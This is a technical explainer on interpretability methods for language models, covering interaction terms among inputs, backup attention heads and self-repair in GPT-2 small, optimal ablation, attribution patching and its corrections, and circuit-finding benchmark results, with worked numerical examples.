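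We can sometimes avoid the choice by redrawing correlated inputs together. In the Y = X example, replacing both inputs with the values from one random row gives the pair an attribution of 3 and uses only combinations that occur in the data. This works only if the pair is independent of the remaining inputs, and it doesn't divide the 3 between x and y. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* proposes rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. Marginal and conditional attributions would then agree, but they would apply to the factors, not the original inputs.

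## Redundant and interacting inputs

A long French sentence contains many signs that it is French, so a classifier can recognise the language without relying on any one word. If we replace one word with an English one, an example from MacLeod and colleagues' post, the classifier still gives French a very high probability. Each word's held attribution is therefore close to zero, even though replacing all the words would change the answer.

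A simplified classifier shows how much we can miss by attributing to one input at a time. Suppose it returns 1 if at least six of a sentence's ten words are French and 0 otherwise, and that all replacement words come from English texts. For a sentence of ten French words, the held attribution of each word is 0, since nine French words remain after we replace it. The averaged attribution is also 0, since one French word among nine English ones is not enough, but the whole-input attribution is 1. Testing pairs of words would not help, because we can replace any four words without changing the output.

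### The interaction term

With two inputs, MacLeod and colleagues define the interaction as the part of the output that remains after we subtract the overall average and both averaged attributions:

I(x0, y0) = f(x0, y0) − E[f(X, Y)] − (E[f(x0, Y)] − E[f(X, Y)]) − (E[f(X, y0)] − E[f(X, Y)])

If the inputs are independent, this simplifies to

I(x0, y0) = f(x0, y0) − E[f(x0, Y)] − E[f(X, y0)] + E[f(X, Y)]

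For the bill xy at (6, 5), the interaction is 30 − 12 − 15 + 6 = 9, the last term of the earlier decomposition 6 + 6 + 9 + 9 = 30.

For a constant function, the interaction is c − c − c + c = 0. For a linear function ax + by + c, it is

(ax0 + by0 + c) − (ax0 + bE[Y] + c) − (aE[X] + by0 + c) + (aE[X] + bE[Y] + c) = 0

because every part appears once with each sign, apart from c, which appears twice with each. The same cancellation happens for any additive function, whatever the shape of its parts.

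Because the interaction is also the held attribution of either input minus its averaged attribution, it is zero everywhere only for additive functions.

We can also compute the interaction by applying the one-input definition twice, first to x and then to y. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) builds a theory on this idea, using a gradient-based attribution method. They tested it on a model fitted to 500 simulated cases with eight inputs, and the pairs it identified matched the products in the formula that generated the data.

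OR and XOR show two ways that attributing an output to a single input can mislead. OR returns 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR returns 1 if exactly one is. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Function | Output | Average | x, held | x, averaged | y, held | y, averaged | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR at (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| XOR at (1, 0) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
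| XOR at (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |

For OR at (1, 1), the held attributions add up to too little and the averaged ones to too much. Adding the interaction of −1/4 to the averaged attributions removes the excess. The interaction is negative because the inputs are redundant, meaning that either one is enough to produce a 1.

For XOR, y is 0 at both (1, 0) and (0, 0), but its held attribution is +1/2 at the first point and −1/2 at the second. The averaged attribution of either input is always 0, because fixing one input alone does not change the average output. The interaction therefore accounts for the whole difference between the output and its average. It is negative at (0, 0) although the inputs are not redundant, so a negative interaction does not prove redundancy.

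### Correlated inputs and larger groups

If the inputs are correlated, E[f(X, Y)] could be the average over the actual rows of the data, or the average when we draw X and Y separately. In their companion paper, MacLeod and colleagues start the decomposition from the average over rows but draw the inputs separately when they compute averaged attributions. The simplified formula for the interaction then needs a correction. If E_sep is the average with separate draws and E_row is the average over rows, the interaction is

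I(x0, y0) = f(x0, y0) − E[f(x0, Y)] − E[f(X, y0)] + E_sep − (E_row − E_sep)

They call the quantity in brackets the generalized covariance. For a product, it is the ordinary covariance.

Suppose the output is xy and Y always equals X in the dataset, whose three rows are (0, 0), (3, 3) and (6, 6). The output averages 15 over these rows and 9 when X and Y are drawn separately, so the covariance is 6. At (6, 6), each averaged attribution is 18 − 9 = 9, and the interaction is 36 − 18 − 18 + 9 − 6 = 3, where the final 6 is the covariance. Adding these terms to the average over rows gives the output, 15 + 9 + 9 + 3 = 36. Without subtracting the covariance, the total would be 42. Subtracting it also makes the interaction average zero over the rows, where it is 3, −6 and 3.

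The generalized covariance is zero for additive functions, however strongly their inputs are correlated. Correlation alone therefore doesn't create an interaction, which comes from how the function combines its inputs.

With n inputs, the decomposition has one term for every subset, or 2ⁿ in all. For independent inputs, the term for a set S is

I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, and v(T) is the expected output when the inputs in T keep their reference values. Ten inputs have 1,024 terms, including 45 for pairs, and twenty inputs have more than a million.

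These terms can be hard to interpret even when the function is simple. In the ten-word French example, every term for a group of one to five words is 0, and each of the 210 groups of six words has a term of 1. Those terms add up to 210, so the terms for larger groups have to offset the excess. The term for all ten words is 126, although the classifier never returns more than 1.

### What a single score per input hides

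Shapley values split each interaction equally among its inputs, so they don't show how much of an input's score came from interactions. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with x₁ + 2x₂x₃ for independent inputs with mean 0. At (1, 1, 1), both functions equal 3 and every input has a Shapley value of 1, but a small increase in x₂ raises the second function twice as much as the first.

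Effects can also cancel within one score. In another of their examples, an admissions rule accepts applicants for whom g + d − 2gd is above 0, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, whereas a man with the same application would score 2. If both inputs have mean 0, her gender has an averaged attribution of 1 and an interaction of −2 with her department. Its Shapley value is 1 − 2/2 = 0, which hides the discrimination, while its held attribution is −1.

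Kumar and colleagues compute a residual for each input to warn users about such cases. They measure how much the expected output changes when the input is added to each possible set of known inputs, then find the closest approximation to these changes that would be possible if the inputs acted independently. The residual is the difference between the measured changes and this approximation. It is zero if the input contributes the same amount regardless of which other inputs are known.

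One test used a decision tree that predicts whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one case, the average prediction was 0.24. Fixing the light level at its actual value raised the average to 0.40, but fixing it after the hour lowered the average from 0.25 to 0.01. The Shapley value of light is the mean of these two changes, (0.16 − 0.24)/2 = −0.04, which makes light look unimportant even though its interaction with the hour is −0.24 − 0.16 = −0.40. The work needed to compute exact residuals grows exponentially with the number of inputs, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 inputs.

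### A cheap check

MacLeod and colleagues suggest a test that avoids computing the interactions one by one. When several attention heads seem to have the same function, a researcher can replace them all at once and compare the change in the output with the sum of the changes from replacing each head alone. For ten heads, this takes eleven averages instead of 1,024. If the joint change differs from the sum, some of the heads interact, but the test doesn't identify which ones.

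For two independent inputs, the joint change minus the sum of the individual changes is −I, where I is the interaction. For OR at (1, 1) this difference is 1/4 − 0 = 1/4, and for the bill at (6, 5) it is 24 − 33 = −9. But it averages to zero over the whole dataset for every function, because the interaction does. Comparing the changes for each reference input, or averaging the squared differences, avoids this cancellation.

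With three or more inputs, interactions can cancel even at a single reference input. Suppose the output is xy − xz, where each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At (1, 1, 1), the interaction of x and y is 1 and that of x and z is −1. The held attributions of x, y and z are 0, 1 and −1, which add up to 0. Replacing all three inputs also changes the output by 0 on average, so the test does not detect either interaction.

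At (1, 1, −1), both interactions are 1. The joint change is 2 and the held attributions add up to 4, so the test now detects the interactions. With independent inputs, the interactions cannot cancel at every reference input, because the terms of the decomposition are uncorrelated. Repeating the test on varied inputs is therefore a good way to detect interactions that cancel at some of them.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

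The best-known example in language models comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, predicts the name at the end of a sentence. In one sentence, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They subtracted the wrong name's score from the right name's score, using the scores from before the model converts them to probabilities. This margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences.

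Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues replaced all three with their average activations on sentences containing three unrelated names. They expected the model to fail, but the margin fell by only 5%. Other heads now copied the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct effect "backup name movers". Before the replacement, four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers, while the other four did various other things.

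Their later tests show that a search can easily miss interactions. To check whether their circuit of 26 heads, which performs most of the task, was complete, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the margins. Removing random sets of heads, or all the heads of one type, produced only small differences. But when they searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

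Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and found that removing the three name movers lowered the margin of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals combined. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if we examine each head only in the intact model.

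The method measures the effect of removing a head in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This growth combines all the interactions between the head and the name movers. With only two inputs and resampling, the growth would be the averaged attribution minus the held attribution, or −I.

The ranking placed a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. To test whether damage in general explained this result, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The figure fell to about 40%, below the 50% expected by chance.

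The comparison somewhat favours their method, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by their effect after the name movers were removed. But measuring effects only after the removal gave just 76% or 77%, so comparing effects before and after it seems to help. The method also requires knowing which heads to remove first.

### Do components really step in?

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected that it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. However, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later layers compensated for a missing attention layer even in models trained without dropout.

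Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text. In one model, Pythia-1B, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair.

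Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the score rose after the replacement. Part of the self-repair comes from a step that rescales the network's activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the rescaling enlarges the contributions of the other components. They roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.

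Another cause is that some later components routinely cancel part of what earlier ones write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the neuron then subtracts nothing. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed to two heads that normally cancel part of their effect.

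This example also shows a weakness in the quick check. Removing the neuron raises the score by 0.7, so the two separate changes add up to +0.4, but removing both components changes the score by −0.3. This difference counts as an interaction under the check, even though every step is linear. It arises because removing the neuron also blocks one of the paths from the head to the output. If we treat the two paths as separate inputs, as MacLeod and colleagues do when they redraw a network as a tree, the changes are −1 and +0.7, which add up to the joint change of −0.3. Some of the extra damage that Gong and colleagues measured could have the same cause.

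In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this kind of permanent opposition explains self-repair in general. They gave four models pairs of statements that differed in one fact and asked whether each statement was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from their original values towards their values on the other statement in the pair, and measured the contributions of later components at each step.

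As the signal weakened, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later components tested changed in a nearly straight line. The contribution of a backup that switched on only when the main neurons failed would have stayed level and then jumped. Of the 68, 52 had been opposing the main neurons and opposed them less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted most of the variation at two intermediate settings. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same pattern, and all seven were opposing heads.

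This is good evidence against a sudden switch in most of these components, but weaker evidence for a single explanation of self-repair, since 13 of the 81 components and three of the ten heads did not fit clearly. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 components for their connection to words about truth and falsehood. They acknowledge that other smooth curves could fit the intermediate settings. Rushing and Nanda thought a single clean explanation was unlikely, and the new results don't rule out a mixture of causes.

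### Measuring interactions among hundreds of inputs

Since we can't compute 2ⁿ terms for a long text, recent methods assume that only a few are large. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words individually give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, whereas SPEX finds that the two words have a positive effect as a pair.

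SPEX masks many combinations of words and records the model's output for each. It chooses the combinations using error-correcting codes, a tool for recovering messages from noisy signals, so that it can find the few large terms without testing every group of words. The terms are those of the ordinary decomposition, except that each input is now a variable for whether a word is kept or masked, with equal probability. Masking is a form of fixed-value replacement, so the results describe how the model responds to gaps, not to other words from the data.

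This choice affects which interactions appear. In the ten-word French example, single words had averaged attributions of 0 because all the replacements were English. If each word is instead French or English with equal probability, each word's averaged attribution is about 0.12, because a single word sometimes brings the number of French words to six.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They used the terms it found to predict the models' outputs for 10,000 new masking patterns per text. On long texts, the predictions were up to 20% more accurate than those from single-input methods. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was between exactly the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

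SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, but it needs roughly 20,000 runs of the model for a text with 100. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It relies on the finding that when a group of words had one of the largest terms, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word did too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the model and reads the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

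XOR lacks this structure because its two inputs interact but neither has an averaged attribution. In the simulations in *ProxySPEX*, the trees did worse on functions like this. SPEX doesn't assume this structure, but it can fail if a model has many interactions of similar size.

Two papers support the assumption that few interactions are large. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) examined 20 prompts in each of twelve combinations of model and dataset, with models including Phi-4, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. It measured the effects of groups of words that matter only when all are present, or when at least one is, and found that most of these effects were negligible. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that the vast majority of interactions were close to zero.

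The same approach works for parts of a network. ProxySPEX switched off combinations of attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice history questions, separately for three early, three middle and three late layers. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Using these results to choose which heads to remove preserved more of the model's accuracy than scoring each head separately.

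## Computing the attribution: random draws, fixed replacements and gradients

In the running example, computing the average in a held attribution takes three runs of the function. With a language model and a million texts, it would take a million runs for a single input. Researchers therefore estimate the average from a random sample, replace it with one run at a fixed value, or predict it from the slope of the function.

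### Random draws

The sampling procedure for one input has four steps:

1. Run the model on the reference input and record the output.
2. Draw a row at random from the data, put its value in place of x0, leave the other inputs alone, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the second step until there are m outputs, and average them.
4. Subtract the average from the output at the reference input.

For x² at x0 = 6, suppose ten draws give 6, 0, 3, 3, 0, 6, 0, 3, 6 and 6. Their squares average 17.1, so the estimated attribution is 36 − 17.1 = 18.9. The exact attribution is 21.

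The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the exact value. It equals the standard deviation of the resampled outputs divided by √m. The ten outputs have a standard deviation of 16.7, so the standard error is 16.7/√10 = 5.3, and an error of 2.1 is unsurprising. Over the whole dataset the standard deviation is √234 = 15.3, which gives a standard error of 1.5 for 100 draws and 0.15 for 10,000. Each further decimal place of precision requires a hundred times as many runs.

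A standard error computed from the sample can be badly wrong when a rare value has a large effect. In the artificial survival example from Ter-Minassian and colleagues, the output drops by 1,000 for one input in a hundred, and an input of 0.5 has an attribution of 10. A sample of 100 draws misses the drop about 37% of the time. The estimate is then close to 0 instead of 10, with an apparent standard error of about 0.03.

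Held attributions for n inputs take one run on the reference input and m runs for each input, or nm + 1 in total. Averaged attributions take (n + 1)m runs, because we also have to estimate the overall average. With n = 10 and m = 100, the totals are 1,001 and 1,100.

An averaged attribution is the difference between two estimated averages, and it helps to compute both from the same random rows. For orders of six items, we draw an order (x′, y′), compute 6y′ − x′y′, and repeat. The variance of this difference is 94, compared with 168 + 94 = 262 if the two averages come from separate samples, so the same accuracy takes little more than a third as many draws.

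In a large network, even one draw per component takes too much computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Measuring the effect of each activation exactly requires a separate run.

### The error of a fixed replacement

Replacing an input with its mean μ takes one run instead of m. To find the error, we subtract the true attribution from the one that mean replacement gives:

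[f(x0) − f(μ)] − [f(x0) − E[f(X)]] = E[f(X)] − f(μ)

For x² at 6, replacing the input with its mean gives an attribution of 36 − 9 = 27. The average output under resampling is 15, so the attribution should be 36 − 15 = 21, and the error is 6. For a linear function, the average output equals the output at the mean, so the error is zero.

The error comes from the curvature of f. For a smooth function, it is roughly half the second derivative at the mean, multiplied by the variance of the input. This is exact for x², since ½ × 2 × 6 = 6. In the earlier example of log-odds and probabilities, this formula gives an error of −0.123, while the actual error is 0.817 − 0.953 = −0.136. Mean replacement therefore gives an input of 6 an attribution of 0.045 in probability, while resampling gives 0.181.

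Since x0 does not appear in the error, mean replacement shifts the attributions of all reference inputs by the same amount. The differences between them stay correct, but comparisons between two inputs of one function may be wrong. For example, the correct attributions for x² + 8y at (6, 5) are 21 for x and 24 for y, but mean replacement gives 27 and 24, which reverses their order.

Replacing the input with zero can give the wrong attribution even for a linear function. For 2x + 1 at x = 6, it gives 13 − 1 = 12 instead of 6, because the mean of X is not zero.

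Sampling has no such bias, so it becomes more accurate than mean replacement after enough draws. For x², its standard error falls below 6 at seven draws. Mean replacement is the better choice when f is nearly linear over the range of the data, or when even seven runs per input take too much compute.

### The dispute over random draws

Redwood Research argues in an appendix to its posts on causal scrubbing that random draws are preferable to zeros and means, because a component may never produce a zero or its mean value. If a component's activations form a ring, for instance, their mean lies in the empty centre, and training has not shaped how the network handles that value.

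Replacing a component with its mean can raise or lower measured performance even if the component is irrelevant to the task. Suppose the replacement happens to make the network's answers larger. It then worsens the answers on examples where the network tends to guess too high, which makes the component look useful, and improves them on examples where the network tends to guess too low, which makes the component look harmful.

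Fixed values also remove variation that the network may depend on. In an example that Redwood admits is somewhat unrealistic, a network has three modules and normally uses M1 and M2. Training sometimes switched M2 off, so the network learned to use M3 in those cases. If we set M2 to zero, M3 takes over and M2 seems not to matter, but if we give M2 a random draw, performance falls sharply. The example separates two easily confused questions, whether the network normally uses M2 (it does) and whether it can do without M2 (it can).

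A randomly drawn activation is realistic by itself, but it may be inconsistent with the activations around it. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this "spoofing". The draw removes the component's information about the current input, but it also inserts information about some other input. If a head normally signals that the right name is Mary, a draw might signal John instead. Some of the damage to the model's output then comes from the false signal rather than the loss of the true one.

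Li and Janson want to measure only the loss, so they ask how well the network could perform if the component carried no information about the input. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's activation with the same constant for every input. They choose the constant that keeps the network's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, and find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

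They prove that no uninformative replacement does less damage than the best constant. The damage from random draws is an average of the damage from many constants, so it cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Zero and the mean are also constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either.

For x², we can compare the four replacements by the damage each causes, measured as the average squared difference between the original and altered outputs over the whole dataset.

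| Replacement | Attribution at x0 = 6 | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 36 | 459 |
| Mean (3) | 27 | 270 |
| Random draws | 21 | 468 |
| Optimal constant (√15, about 3.87) | 21 | 234 |

Random draws give the right attribution but do the most damage. The attribution is based on the difference between the original output and the average of the resampled outputs, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Damage is measured for each draw separately, and half of the 468 comes from the spread among the draws. Li and Janson's objection is therefore weaker against the attribution than against importance scores based on damage, but it still applies when contradictory activations consistently push the output in one direction.

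The optimal constant, √15, gives the right attribution here because the function's output at √15 is 15, which is also its average output. With several inputs, the same constant is used for every combination of the other inputs' values, so the two methods generally disagree. The constant is also a value that X never takes, which is Redwood's objection to the mean.

### Optimal ablation in experiments

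Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small with the name-prediction task that Wang and colleagues had studied. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero replacement, 33.0% as much as mean replacement and 17.7% as much as resampling. The proof guarantees only that these figures are at most 100%. Judging by these figures, mean replacement seems to have done roughly half as much damage as resampling, which is the same ratio as for a linear function under squared error.

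Low damage alone does not show that a method ranks components correctly. To check the rankings, Li and Janson compared them with the ranking from counterfactual replacement, which takes each activation from a matched prompt, here the same sentence with different names. Most of the sentence stays the same, so the replacement should conflict less with the rest of the network. The ranking from optimal ablation correlated at 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. This is good evidence for optimal ablation if we accept counterfactual replacement as the standard. The correlations also suggest that resampling and the mean are about equally good for ranking, and that zero is much worse.

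They also looked for circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task while the method replaces everything else. With 1,000 connections, the best circuit's predictions differed from the original ones by 32% less under optimal ablation than under counterfactual replacement, 62% less than under mean replacement and 88% less than under resampling.

Under the older replacements, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84% to 85% less damage than the one Wang and colleagues built by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less damage. Li and Janson infer that the older methods had exaggerated the hand-built circuit's faults. But the constants are fitted to each circuit, so they could also compensate for real gaps in it.

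Optimal ablation has not replaced the simpler methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found it too slow to run on the larger models in *MIB*, their benchmark of interpretability methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, lists zero, mean and resampled values as the usual replacements. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* mentions optimal ablation as an option but does not use it.

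### Estimating the attribution from a gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models, avoids running the model again for each component. It measures the slope of the output at the reference input and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the replacement value. The estimated change is the slope multiplied by the distance. Averaging over random replacements gives

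A(x0) ≈ f′(x0) × (x0 − E[X])

Only the mean of X appears in this formula, so the estimate is the same whether we intend to resample the input or replace it with its mean. The formula also saves a lot of computation. According to Kramár and colleagues, two forward runs and one backward pass give an estimate for every component on a pair of prompts.

The slope alone is not an attribution. In its tests on the Lorenz-63 equations, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* treats slopes as measures of sensitivity, the effect of a small change. For x² at 3, the slope is 6 and the exact attribution is −6, but the estimated attribution is 0 because 3 is the mean.

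The estimate is exact for linear functions because their slope is constant. The table compares it with mean replacement and the exact attribution for some of the earlier functions. In the last two rows, the function converts X, the log-odds, into a probability.

| Function | Slope at x0 | Gradient estimate | Mean replacement | Exact attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 1 at 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
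| x² at 6 | 12 | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| Probability at 6 | 0.0025 | 0.007 | 0.045 | 0.181 |
| Probability at 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.453 | −0.317 |

At log-odds of 6 the probability is saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that small changes in the input barely move it. The slope is nearly zero, so the estimate misses almost all of the attribution. At log-odds of 0 the curve is steepest, and the estimate is too large because it would require an average probability of 1.25, which is impossible.

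### What AtP* corrected

Kramár and colleagues found the same failure inside language models. An attention head compares two sets of activations, called queries and keys, to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for each token it might copy from. The softmax function that produces these weights is flat when a weight is near 0 or 1. If a head attends almost entirely to one token, the gradient is therefore small and its queries and keys appear hardly to matter, although replacing one could move the head's attention to another token.

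The improved method, AtP*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

AtP* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the pass that blocks the layer responsible for the cancellation, the direct effect is no longer cancelled.

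On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found the most important components with less computation using plain attribution patching than using the alternatives they tried, which included replacing random groups of components. AtP* missed fewer important components than the plain version. In a test that asked Pythia-12B for a city's country, most of the improvement for attention components came from recalculating the attention weights. The repeated backward passes helped less when averaging over many prompts, because cancellation depends on the prompt. For neurons averaged over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the plain version.

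They use the gradient as a filter, then measure the highest-ranked components exactly. The exact measurements remove false positives but don't find components the filter missed. To check for these, they replace random groups of the remaining components and calculate how large an effect the filter could have missed. Their tests evaluate the ranking of components, so they are not evidence that the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

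### Curvature and other corrections

Later work measured the error in the sizes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split it into a term for the curvature of the output and a smaller remainder. For one input, the corrected estimate of the change from x0 to x′ is

f′(x0)(x′ − x0) + ½ f″(x0)(x′ − x0)²

For x² at 6, the average of (X − 6)² is 15, so the correction lowers the gradient estimate from 36 to the exact value, 21. For the saturated probability at 6, the correction raises the estimate only from 0.007 to 0.026, still far below 0.181, because the curvature there is also close to zero. To fix this, one can divide the path to the replacement into short steps and measure the slope and curvature at each.

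In a network, the relevant curvature is that of the whole function from the component to the output. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. They conclude that local fixes such as recalculating attention weights cannot remove most of the error. This is plausible, but their main comparison leaves out AtP* because AtP* works on smaller components.

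They measured the average error on the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For name prediction in Llama-3.1-8B, attribution patching had an error of 19.8%, which fell to 8.4% with one correction and 3.5% with five steps. For factual recall in Gemma-2-9B, five steps reduced the error only from 60.8% to 56.9%. For name prediction in Pythia-410M, one correction raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, but five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

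The size of the curvature term relative to the gradient estimate also indicates which estimates to distrust. In a test on Pythia-410M, this ratio exceeded 0.3 for 89% of the components with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the components over that threshold had errors that large, so the ratio is better for choosing which estimates to check than which to discard.

A few exact measurements can also correct the estimates for components that aren't measured. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on one prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for all the others. On Gemma-2-9B this reduced the average error by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates.

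The gains are larger across many prompts because each component's errors tend to be similar from prompt to prompt. For average effects in factual completion, corrections learned from a separate set of prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues project that within a few thousand prompts, the corrections save more computation than the exact measurements use.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, averages the slope along the straight line from the replacement to the reference input. With one input, multiplying this average by the distance gives f(x0) − f(x′) exactly. From log-odds of 0 to 6 the average slope is 0.083, while the slope at 6 is 0.0025, so saturation no longer hides the effect. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a handful of points on the line. The most common version for circuits moves all the input tokens at once,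 so it is not exact for any single component.

### Scores on current benchmarks

Mueller and colleagues compared many of these methods on four tasks and four language models. Each method ranks the connections between components. The researchers keep a share of the highest-ranked connections, from 0.1% to all of them, and replace the values of the rest with those from a matched prompt. The kept connections form a circuit, which scores 0 if it performs like a network with everything replaced and 1 if it favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

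The benchmark summarises the scores in two ways. The circuit-model distance is the average gap between the score and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio is the average score across those sizes, so higher is better. The table gives the distance on three tests, using figures from Mueller and colleagues and from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition that used the same benchmark.

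| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, matched prompts | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Gradient, matched prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Gradient, optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, matched prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

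Matched prompts did better than means and optimal constants, but the benchmark also uses matched prompts to test the circuits, and Mueller and colleagues say they expected this advantage. A matched prompt is a single alternative chosen for each example, not a random draw from the data. The table therefore doesn't show which method best estimates an attribution under resampling.

Exact patching measures each connection's effect without approximation, but it does much worse than the gradient on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow, and effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together. The interactions among backup heads in GPT-2 small make the second reason credible.

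Integrated gradients had the best average performance in the original comparison. The hybrid ensemble, a competition entry, averages the scores from three gradient methods with those from a method that learns which connections to keep. Arad and colleagues also describe an entry that recalculates gradient scores on resampled training examples and drops connections whose scores have an unstable sign. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that gradient scores vary widely between inputs.

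These methods are still in regular use. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) applies attribution patching and its integrated-gradient versions to study how an initial number influences a model's answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests relevance patching, which changes the rules for passing gradients backwards, and reports that it works well for connections between large components of Llama 3.1.

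The highest scores now come from methods that learn a ranking of components directly. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a score for each component. At each step, it keeps a random number of the top-ranked components, partly replaces the others, and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's answer. It leads the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average performance ratio of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

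A ratio of 5.6 means that the circuits' output favours the right answer far more strongly than the full model's does. Leaving out components that push the output away from the right answer can have this effect, so a high ratio does not show that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that scores far above 1 at some sizes can hide poor ones at others, and that large circuits dominate the average. The distance does not reward ratios above 1, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that this measure penalises methods for correctly finding components with strong negative effects.

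In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of heads by replacing whole sets of them together, while holding some later heads at their original values so that these cannot compensate. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14 when measured separately. Averaging over sets of heads and held values reversed the order, giving 0.60 for the backup name movers and 1.16 for the name movers. On the benchmark's public test data, their method achieved a smaller circuit-model distance than Matryoshka attribution.

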